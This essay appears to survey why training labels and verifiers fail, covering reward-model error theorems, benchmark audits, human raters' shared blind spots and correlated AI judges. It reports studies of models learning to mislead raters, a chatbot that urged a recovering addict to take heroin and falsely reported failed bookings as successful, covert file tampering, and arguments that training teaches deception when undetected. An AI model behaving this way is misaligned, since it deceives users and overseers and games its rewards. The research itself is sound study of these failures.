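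Reinforcement learning sets no such cap. If a phrase goes from one output in 10,000 to nearly all of them, M is about 10,000 and 3M/n is 3, which is useless as a limit because an error rate can never exceed 1. The KL penalty restrains how far the policy moves on average, but it still allows a few outputs to become far more common.

### How a low average error can allow the worst policy

The same gap appears when a reward model assigns the scores. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues asked when a small error on the training data guarantees a good policy. They measured a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They measured a reward model's error by the average difference between its scores and the true reward on the training data, divided by the range of the true reward.

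Their theorem holds for any error limit ε and any level of regret L. If a policy has regret of at least L, and everything it ever does makes up less than a share ε of the training data, then that bad policy is optimal under some reward model with an average error of at most ε.

The proof uses a reward model that agrees with the true reward everywhere, except that it gives everything the bad policy does the highest possible score. The data contain so little of this behavior that the model's average error stays below ε, yet no policy can score higher than the bad one.

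Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. People can write a harmful answer in countless styles, and some, such as the paper's example of replacing every space with a cat emoji, will be almost absent from the data. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Answer to a dangerous request | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
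|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Instructions in plain English | 29.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with cat emojis for spaces | 0.01% | 0 | 1.1 |

The reward model is wrong only in the last row, so its average error is 0.0001 × 1.1, or 0.00011. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will always give dangerous instructions with cat emojis, and its regret is 1. An auditor who compared the learned and true rewards on 10,000 random answers from the same data would have a 37 per cent chance of drawing none in that style.

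A small enough average error guarantees a good policy if every possible output has some probability of appearing in the data. But even in the best case, the guarantee that Fluri and colleagues prove requires the average error to be below the probability of the rarest output, multiplied by L (the regret the developer will accept) and divided by √2. If the rarest output has a probability of one in a trillion and L is 0.1, the average error must be below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They also show that no guarantee of this kind could allow an average error more than √2 times as large.

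Collecting different data may not help. Suppose there are 3,334 non-overlapping harmful styles. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one share must be below 0.0003. Every possible training set is therefore unsafe in this sense for an error limit of 0.0003. Fluri and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty, on the condition that every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

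These are worst-case results. They show that a harmful reward model can fit the data, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues expect neural networks to do better than the worst case, as they often do elsewhere, and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. But the theorem does show that developers cannot infer a good policy from a low average error alone. They also need a reason to expect the reward model to score unfamiliar outputs sensibly.

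### Whether a verifier's errors shift as the policy improves

An early audit would remain useful if the verifier's error rate stayed the same whatever the policy produced. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's, presumably because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In another study, a policy trained on the verdicts of a weak AI judge, which marked medical answers against written criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 per cent. A strong judge showed no such trend.

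One common way of labelling the steps in a mathematical argument depends directly on the policy. The policy continues from a step several times, and a program labels the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, point out that a good policy may correct a wrong step and reach the right answer anyway, so the step is labelled correct. With eight continuations, a wrong step has a 57 per cent chance of passing if the policy recovers 10 per cent of the time, and the same step has a 94 per cent chance if the policy recovers 30 per cent of the time. When Xie and colleagues used seven different models to generate the continuations, the labels matched human judgements between 61.0 and 66.5 per cent of the time.

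Other verifiers have stayed about as reliable throughout training, including the tests in Zhang's experiment with short Python problems. The result was similar for larger software tasks. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote extra tests for 143 tasks and used them to recheck code that had passed the original tests. The extra tests rejected about 19 per cent of that code throughout training.

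Both studies used fairly small models, short runs and tests written for individual tasks, which may give a policy few exploits that work across tasks. Gupta and Joshi treat a shift in errors as a hypothesis for verifiers that compare outputs with an answer key or tests, since most of the direct evidence comes from a verifier that does neither. A developer has to measure the errors, because neither a shift nor stability can be safely assumed.

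### What audits have found

In practice, audits of widely used datasets usually find many errors, so the question of what a clean result would establish seldom arises. Gupta and Joshi collect several earlier examples. A 2023 audit of HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems, found faults in 11 per cent of its reference solutions. About 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on steps in mathematical reasoning, were reportedly wrong. A later audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected found that 38.5 per cent were correct.

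Errors can survive careful screening, even in a widely checked software benchmark. SWE-bench is a collection of real bugs from public software projects, and it uses hidden tests to check whether a model has fixed each one. In 2024, OpenAI had three expert engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, the company reported a new audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

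The 138 problems checked were ones a model had failed to solve, not a random sample. Faulty tests make failure more likely, so the 59.4 per cent is probably too high for the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the problems checked were faulty, which means at least 16 per cent of the 500 were, even if the other 362 had no faults. In one faulty problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.

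OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that advice five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the 731 tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1 per cent broken. Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the rest.

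The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which is the kind of fault that matters most for training. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. A test that rejects good fixes is usually noticed when a competent solution fails, but an incomplete fix that passes gives the same result as a good one.

Developers use those two benchmarks mainly to measure finished models, but training collections rely on the same kind of hidden tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection built for training, in November 2026. Two AI models read each requirement in the tests and flagged any that might reject a correct fix. The team counted a flag as an error only if a model wrote a reasonable alternative fix that the tests rejected. By this standard, the tests for 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55 per cent, rejected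 correct fixes.

They looked for false positives by examining 1,854 different fixes that had passed the tests on the remaining tasks. They counted a fix as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a program demonstrated something the fix had broken, which was true of 26.1 per cent. For another 37.3 per cent, at least one model did not judge the fix correct, but the team could not confirm that it was wrong. The true share of wrong fixes might therefore be far above a quarter.

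Zhang, Xu and colleagues also re-examined a random sample of 79 tasks that their audit had cleared and found errors in two. By the method behind the rule of three, this result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 8 per cent among the cleared tasks. The audit probably made SWE-Gym much cleaner, but dozens of the tasks that passed could still be faulty.

### Auditing the policy's own outputs

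A developer can avoid much of the mismatch between natural and induced distributions by repeatedly sampling the policy's current outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. More frequent checks would also show when a problem begins.

Repeated audits are good at catching exploitable errors, because these usually have to become common before they do much damage. Once an error appears in 1 per cent of outputs, an auditor who checks 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of finding it. At 10 per cent, about 30 checks give the same chance. Small, regular samples can therefore catch an exploit that 10,000 checks before training missed. The developer can then return to an earlier saved version of the policy, repair the labeller and resume training. The audits must be frequent, since Egashira's policies learned to exploit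 a tolerance within about 50 steps.

Audits have also produced useful repairs. When a SWE-Gym test checked for something the task description left out, Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to add the missing requirement to the description, and they removed the tasks they could not repair. In one case, adding a single sentence raised a model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs of each.

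Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard or broken. This easier method did not work as well. It removed 40 per cent of the tasks that rejected correct fixes, but those tasks had almost no influence on training because every attempt at them earned the same reward of zero. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved stayed in the collection and continued to affect the policy.

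False positives proved harder to repair. Zhang, Xu and colleagues turned the mistakes they had confirmed into 493 new tests, which caught about a quarter of the wrongly approved fixes in a later sample from training. In the two runs compared, however, a policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than one trained without them. Scores on the two benchmarks did not change detectably either, but some wrong fixes also pass the benchmarks' own tests, so the scores could not have shown whether the policy was making fewer such mistakes. Repairs have worked better on simpler tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst sets of tests in Zhang's collection of short Python problems removed about half of the false positives.

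Every repair also creates a slightly different labeller, and earlier checks that found no errors may not apply to it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount, and that engineers can regain confidence only by running the new version for a long time without failures. The same caution applies to labels. Egashira's team found that removing one side of a checker's tolerance made the policy worse.

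Even frequent audits are unlikely to catch a trigger while it is rare. Suppose a trigger appears in one output in a million, and an auditor examines 300 outputs on each of 100 occasions during training. The auditor has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing the trigger in those 30,000 outputs, while a run of 100 million outputs would include it about 100 times. A later audit will probably catch the trigger if training makes it common, but the auditor will probably never see one that stays rare, even if it does serious harm each time.

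## Errors that human labellers cannot see

An audit can find a wrong label only if the auditor judges better than the labeller did. The calculations for clean audits assumed an auditor who is always right, but for many tasks no such person exists. When someone rates a long legal argument or a complicated program, the auditor is usually another person with similar training and limits, so whatever fooled the labeller will often fool the auditor too.

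### Auditors who share the labeller's blind spots

Suppose that 5 per cent of labels are wrong and that an auditor repeats nine in ten of the labeller's mistakes. If the auditor rechecks 10,000 labels, about 500 are wrong but the auditor disputes only 50, so the estimated error rate is 0.5 per cent. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5 per cent. If the auditor repeats every mistake, the auditor finds no errors at any sample size. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on how often the two people disagree, which is little evidence of how often both are wrong.

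Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), asked students to judge whether programs written by AI models were correct, and compared their verdicts with the results of a full set of tests. Different students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, where 1 means perfect agreement, but only 0.49 with the test results. Checking the labels against a second student's verdicts would therefore have made them look more accurate than they were.

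An expert with a week to spare may find an error that a rater missed in ten minutes, and some bad advice can be recognised by its consequences. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats systematic error by human raters as an open problem, and assumes that each output has a quality that somebody could in theory discover. A developer can check labels against that quality only where somebody has discovered it. Researchers who study these errors have the same difficulty, so they use tasks whose answers they know and hide the answers from the raters. Nobody can count the mistakes raters make on tasks that are beyond everyone's ability.

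### The argument that training fits the labeller's mistakes

According to a well-known argument, a system trained on human labels will learn the labellers' hidden errors. People's mistakes follow regular patterns, so a rule that predicts those mistakes matches the labels better than the rule the designers intended, and training favours the better match. The system therefore learns what people approve of, including their mistakes.

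Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that human raters make errors regular enough to describe briefly, so the best prediction of their ratings has to include the errors. A system that maximised the ratings would then seek out the cases where people wrongly give high ones. The argument is the twentieth point in his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal.

### How regular people's mistakes are

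Before designing their training, Wen and colleagues watched how students checked programs. The students mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided large or complicated inputs. The researchers then tried a crude rule that approved any program that passed its two easiest tests. The students' verdicts correlated with the rule's at 0.59, more strongly than with whether the programs were correct.

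Some human error is less regular, and developers can remove much of it. AISI suggests weighting judgements by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, or letting raters discuss an output before they score it. Pooling works well against independent mistakes. If five raters each have a 20 per cent chance of approving a bad answer, a majority will approve it about 6 per cent of the time. But if the answer is convincing enough that each rater has a 60 per cent chance of approving it, a majority will approve it about 68 per cent of the time, so pooling makes the label worse.

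In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people's single answers with majority votes on eight sets of difficult questions. Voting raised accuracy from 43.5 to 49.9 per cent overall. On SHADE-Arena, a test of spotting deception by AI agents, accuracy fell from 43.8 to 42.2 per cent, but with only 64 questions the drop could easily be due to chance.

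### Why predicting the mistakes gives a better fit

Consider again the robot that placed its hand between the camera and the object. Suppose people label 1,000 clips as grasps or misses, and label 30 misses as grasps because the hand hides the gap. A model trained on these labels gives each possible label a probability, and its penalty on a clip is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the label that the person chose. The intended rule, "the hand holds the object", disagrees with 30 labels. It does best by giving each of its verdicts a probability of 97 per cent, for a total penalty of

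970 × (−ln 0.97) + 30 × (−ln 0.03) ≈ 30 + 105 = 135.

The rule "the hand appears to hold the object" matches every label, so a model using it can predict each label with probability close to 1, which brings the penalty close to zero. If the 30 mistakes had been random, the intended rule would have fitted the labels about as well as any other.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more worrying version. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose video people would judge good. In some sequences, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that video, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the camera would be wrong.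 The designers therefore train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms, so it reports the theft. The "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe, so it says the diamond is safe. People supply the training answers, so when they make a mistake, the human simulator matches it and the direct translator does not. If people make no mistakes, both reporters match the training answers perfectly, which is a separate problem. ARC looks for any plausible case in which a training plan fails, so this example shows that the plan can fail but not how likely that is.

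A rule that fits the labels better can still be worse overall if it is much more complicated. One idealised way to weigh fit against complexity is to add the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A penalty of 135 corresponds to about 194 bits, so thirty similar mistakes would justify adding an exception to the intended rule if the exception took fewer than 194 bits to describe. A single mistake in 1,000 labels would justify only about 11 bits. By this measure, one mistake would not favour a whole simulation of a human unless the model already had most of that simulation. Language models may well have it, since they learn from a vast amount of writing by people with mistaken beliefs.

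Many useful exceptions are also short. Steven Byrnes points out in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that game-playing systems can already learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. Byrnes sees no reason why a more capable system could not learn that breaking a rule is bad except when nobody will notice.

### Whether training finds the better fit

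The claim that training favours the better fit is easiest to defend for a reward model, because it is trained directly to predict labels, while a policy learns from them less directly. A reward model trained on the 1,000 clips will tend to score apparent grasps highly.

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that capable models would exploit raters' mistakes. Cotra imagined a model that learns many kinds of task from human feedback, understands that people are training it, and can work out which actions they will rate most highly. On almost any task, such a model could get slightly higher ratings by telling raters what they want to hear or by playing down small faults in its work. Training would therefore strengthen the habit of working out what earns reward, which Cotra called "playing the training game". This claim is about behaviour and leaves open whether the model would value reward for its own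 sake or pursue it as a means to something else.

Sceptics reply that honest help and high ratings rarely conflict. If a model has already learned to do what people want, a few mistaken ratings may not change it much. Cotra expects constant pressure to deceive because small deceptions are nearly always available. They disagree largely about how often deception gets higher ratings than honest work, and a labelling error is exploitable only when it does.

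Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, doubts that trained systems come to pursue reward. Turner sees reward as a tool that shapes the system by strengthening whatever computation produced the rewarded output, not as a goal given to the system. A policy that earned approval by helping people might come to value helping them, and never look for ways to fool them even if fooling them would score higher. As a partial parallel, neuroscientists who know that electrical stimulation of the brain can be highly rewarding do not generally use it on themselves.

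This is a good objection to the claim that training must produce a desire for approval, but it is weaker against the claim that training teaches particular exploits. The robot learned its trick by trial and error, and did not need to want anything from its evaluators.

### Punishing the lies that people detect

Byrnes argues that giving a policy a negative reward when it is caught lying may teach it not to get caught. Raters can punish only the lies they detect, so the rewards are always consistent with the rule "do not lie when people will find out" but sometimes conflict with the rule "do not lie". If training favours the rule that fits the rewards better, it will favour the first. Byrnes's argument concerns a future kind of AI that plans far ahead and gets most of its ability from reinforcement learning, and he does not think that current training on human feedback has this effect.

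Developers could also set traps in which the AI seems to have a chance to break a rule unobserved. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doubts that they would change what a capable AI wants. The AI might learn only to tell traps from real opportunities, just as a prisoner who has suffered for several escape attempts will still leave if a riot opens the gates.

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader replied that overseers only have to be good enough that the system in training cannot systematically exploit them, which is hard but much easier than catching everything. The reader also objected that the argument assumes the adversarial AI has flawless abilities but the AI assistants helping the overseers are flawed. Byrnes accepted that good assistants might stop small deceptions from growing into large ones, and revised the essay. But Byrnes still holds that a system rewarded for even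 minor undetected violations will learn to want more of them.

Another reader asked whether the argument would condemn every imperfect reward. Byrnes aims it at rewards that depend only on outward behaviour, and hopes that some rewards based on a system's internal workings could avoid the problem. The reader pointed out that a system might learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity such a reward relied on, and Byrnes partly agreed. Condemning every imperfect reward would be a serious weakness in an argument meant to guide developers, because every real reward is imperfect and many have done little harm in experiments. Asking whether a policy can systematically exploit the overseers at least separates some imperfect rewards from others.

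### Training that made mistakes harder to see

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes more convincing. In one task, Llama-2-7B, a small language model, answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They trained it against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the other task, a small coding model earned a reward for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests.

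People then judged the model's outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes for each question. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The raters did not know which version had produced each output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
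|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' accuracy barely changed, but raters approved their outputs more often. The raters spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so reduced effort does not explain the higher approval. When the trained question-answering model defended a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained coding model wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the tests the student raters thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled raters far less often.

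At these rates, training can also make a majority vote more likely than a single rater to approve a wrong answer. Suppose that every wrong answer fools each rater independently at the average rate. With the task-specific reward model, a majority of five raters would approve 33 per cent of wrong answers before training, compared with 41 per cent for a single rater. After training, the majority would approve 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a single rater.

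Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that honest answers had little chance in the question-answering experiments. The software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded. The software also cut about a third of the programming problems short.

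They reran the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and made other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 per cent in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on other details of the set-up. They did not repeat the human study.

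Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs, and that real raters do not have time to check a long article for every answer.

In the rerun, the policy could find the right answer, the reward model could check it against the passage, and training improved accuracy. This makes the original study poor evidence about what well-run training does by default. Its human results still support the narrower conclusion that a policy that learned to satisfy a reward model with no access to the facts also became better at fooling people who had the facts but only three minutes to check them. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on users' feedback has had this effect in real products.

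### Users whose feedback can be gamed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this kind of training. Language models played users who talked about personal problems, asked a chatbot to make bookings, sought advice on risky choices, or discussed politics. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to make its best-rated conversations more likely and its worst-rated ones less likely. The chatbot learned to encourage a recovering addict to take heroin before a stressful evening, and to report that bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

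In one experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and sometimes scored better.

The simulated users approved of these errors, but an outsider could have seen them. Anyone who read the advice about heroin would know it was bad, and anyone with the booking tool's log would notice the lie. An auditor who read 150 random conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one with a vulnerable user. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a similar case, in which a model gives a pleasing answer and secretly alters a file to make the answer appear true. An auditor would have to look at the model's actions to catch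 that, since the answer and the file would agree.

Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to remove. Adding examples of safe conduct to the training data reduced it only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led the model to learn subtler manipulation. Something similar follows from Byrnes's argument, but the model needs no foresight or hidden motive for this to happen. If a filter removes only the obvious manipulation, the subtle kind stays in the data and training reinforces it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback is not typical of real users, so the experiment shows what such feedback can teach a model but not how common the problem is.

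### Raters with more time, information or help

Wen's raters worked quickly and alone, while *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave people much more time. In its main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 version of OpenAI's model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that most, but not all, of the answers were right.

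GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. After their research, the participants were right 74 per cent of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. GPT-4 also suggested research questions to half of them, and that group was right 73 per cent of the time. Experts judged only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions likely to help.

Researching a question increased people's confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including among participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that when people confirmed any part of the model's explanation, they became more confident in its conclusion. Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and scored 73 per cent on average. Two of them scored 89.6 and 87.5 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen one. The group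 is too small for the result to be conclusive, but it suggests that seeing the answer first may hold back the best researchers.

In an earlier experiment, 192 people questioned the older GPT-3.5 about four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, still short of the model's own 75 per cent. Some participants first read arguments for both answers, which made no difference overall but meant they were right more often when the model was wrong. Others caught mistakes by getting the model to contradict itself, which would not work against a model that was consistently wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results cover only simple forms of help.

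Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. It answered 68.9 per cent of their difficult questions correctly, compared with 49.9 per cent for a majority of human participants. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Always choosing correctly between them would therefore have given a score of about 78 per cent, since both were wrong on the other 22 per cent. The researchers chose between them by how confident each was and reached only 69.3 per cent.

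They also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. They improved by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct answers, but to audit the model's work, they would need to catch wrong ones. Splitting questions into smaller parts, some of which people answered, raised accuracy by 25 points on a set of reading questions but did not help with detecting deception.

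People can still help when they know or notice something the model misses. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when a model was unsure whether statements were factually accurate, it was right only 60 per cent of the time, while unaided raters were right 69.3 per cent of the time. But raters relied too much on the model when they saw its verdict together with its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Showing them a debate, or search results alone, had little effect in either direction, perhaps because raters ignored them.

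Debate is meant to help by having an opponent expose flaws that the judge would have missed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could interfere with this. The researchers had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length. The 369 human judges shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to confirm the effect of any one technique. It also does not show that training would produce these techniques, because the researchers told the models to use them and kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge.

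Only 30 per cent of judges could say which side had used the biased rhetoric. Those who could chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Among the judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Nobody had told them to do this, and researchers have not yet tested whether telling other judges to do so would help.

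## Labels produced by AI systems

Human labellers miss many of the errors that matter, and they can read only a small share of what a policy produces. Developers therefore use AI models to replace human labellers and to check their work, which makes checking much cheaper. But AI labellers also make mistakes, and other AI labellers will often miss them.

### What AI labellers do better

A strict audit of a long training run requires hundreds of millions of checks. No team of people could make that many, but a model that takes a few seconds per output could, given enough computers. AI labelling can also be fast enough to use throughout training. Gupta and Joshi describe a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that re-examines only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. Using it made each training step 6 per cent longer and raised the policy's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

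Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation costs more as models' reasoning gets longer, and that on tasks near or beyond expert level people may need a model's help to find mistakes at all. Models are also often more accurate than people. On the difficult questions that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini beat a majority vote of people by 19 points.

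That advantage varies widely. Gupta and Joshi report a test on MATH-500 in which a language model serving as verifier approved 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers but approved no wrong ones. Most AI judges err towards approval, which is more dangerous because only false positives can be exploitable. Exceptions include a reward model that approved 2.0 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

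The consistency of AI labelers can make their errors easier to exploit. A tired person who approves a bad answer today may reject it tomorrow, and training can absorb a lot of error of that kind. A model with fixed settings usually gives the same answer the same label, so if it wrongly approves answers that open with a certain phrase, a policy can learn to use that phrase. However, a developer can run the model on thousands of variations of one answer to find what caused the mistake, which would be impractical with a human rater.

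### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

A developer who distrusts one judge can use several and take a majority vote. This works well if models from different companies make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and DeepSeek's. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key used the majority view of 100 people for each of the 1,000 items.

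Individual judges were right between 64 and 72 per cent of the time. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of nine judges with these error rates would be right about 94 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. The actual majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time.

The number of effective votes expresses how much the judges' shared mistakes cost. Suppose each of k votes has variance v and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ. The average of the votes then has variance

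(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In Kohli's panel φ was 0.391, so n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18. The nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. As the number of judges k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges of this kind would not make the panel as informative as three independent judges.

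Unanimity among the judges was weaker evidence of a correct label than it looks. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them, whereas independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

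Some of these shared mistakes may be defensible readings, because a third of the items were the ones on which people disagreed most. But the result does not depend on that task alone, since Kohli found 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for mixed panels. On RewardBench, the errors of leading judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as for two Google models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83.

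Effective votes measure independence, not accuracy. A judge that answered by coin toss would be uncorrelated with the others, so it would raise the count without adding information. The open-weight judges were less accurate on RewardBench, so part of the gain may come from such noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of comparisons about safety, the leading judges had little advantage in accuracy, and the mixture still raised the count from 1.96 to 3.11.

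Errors that the judges share matter most for training, because a majority vote removes a quirk that only one judge has but still rewards a trigger that fools most of the panel. A second AI judge may not reveal the problem either. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained policies against AI judges and evaluated them with a separate judge that they treated as the standard. When the training judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy learned to write answers that also fooled the standard judge, and it won 89.6 per cent of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

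### Labels that a policy makes for itself

Majority voting among a policy's own answers produces labels without an outside labeller. Wilson and colleagues found that unrelated mistakes can largely cancel within one training step. Over many steps, however, the labels change the policy, which then produces different labels.

Suppose a policy attempts a hard question 64 times, never finds the correct answer, and has its most common answer used as the label. If that answer appears only four times, the label is wrong but 60 of the 64 rewards are right, because the other 60 answers are also wrong and receive no reward. Training then makes the labelled answer more common. Once it appears in 60 of 64 attempts, 60 of the rewards are wrong.

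Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, only 37 per cent of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. Short training on a small set of questions can therefore help. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent, though the model may have seen the problems before.

Results get worse with longer training. Another study compared several rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, such as agreement among its answers or its confidence in them. With a full-sized collection of questions, training on any of these rewards eventually collapsed, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run reported elsewhere, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent while its training reward rose, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought that training was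 going well.

An average score can also fail to show damage. Across three models in another study, training on self-generated labels made the models lose the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of the problems and gain it for only 0.7 per cent, while first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

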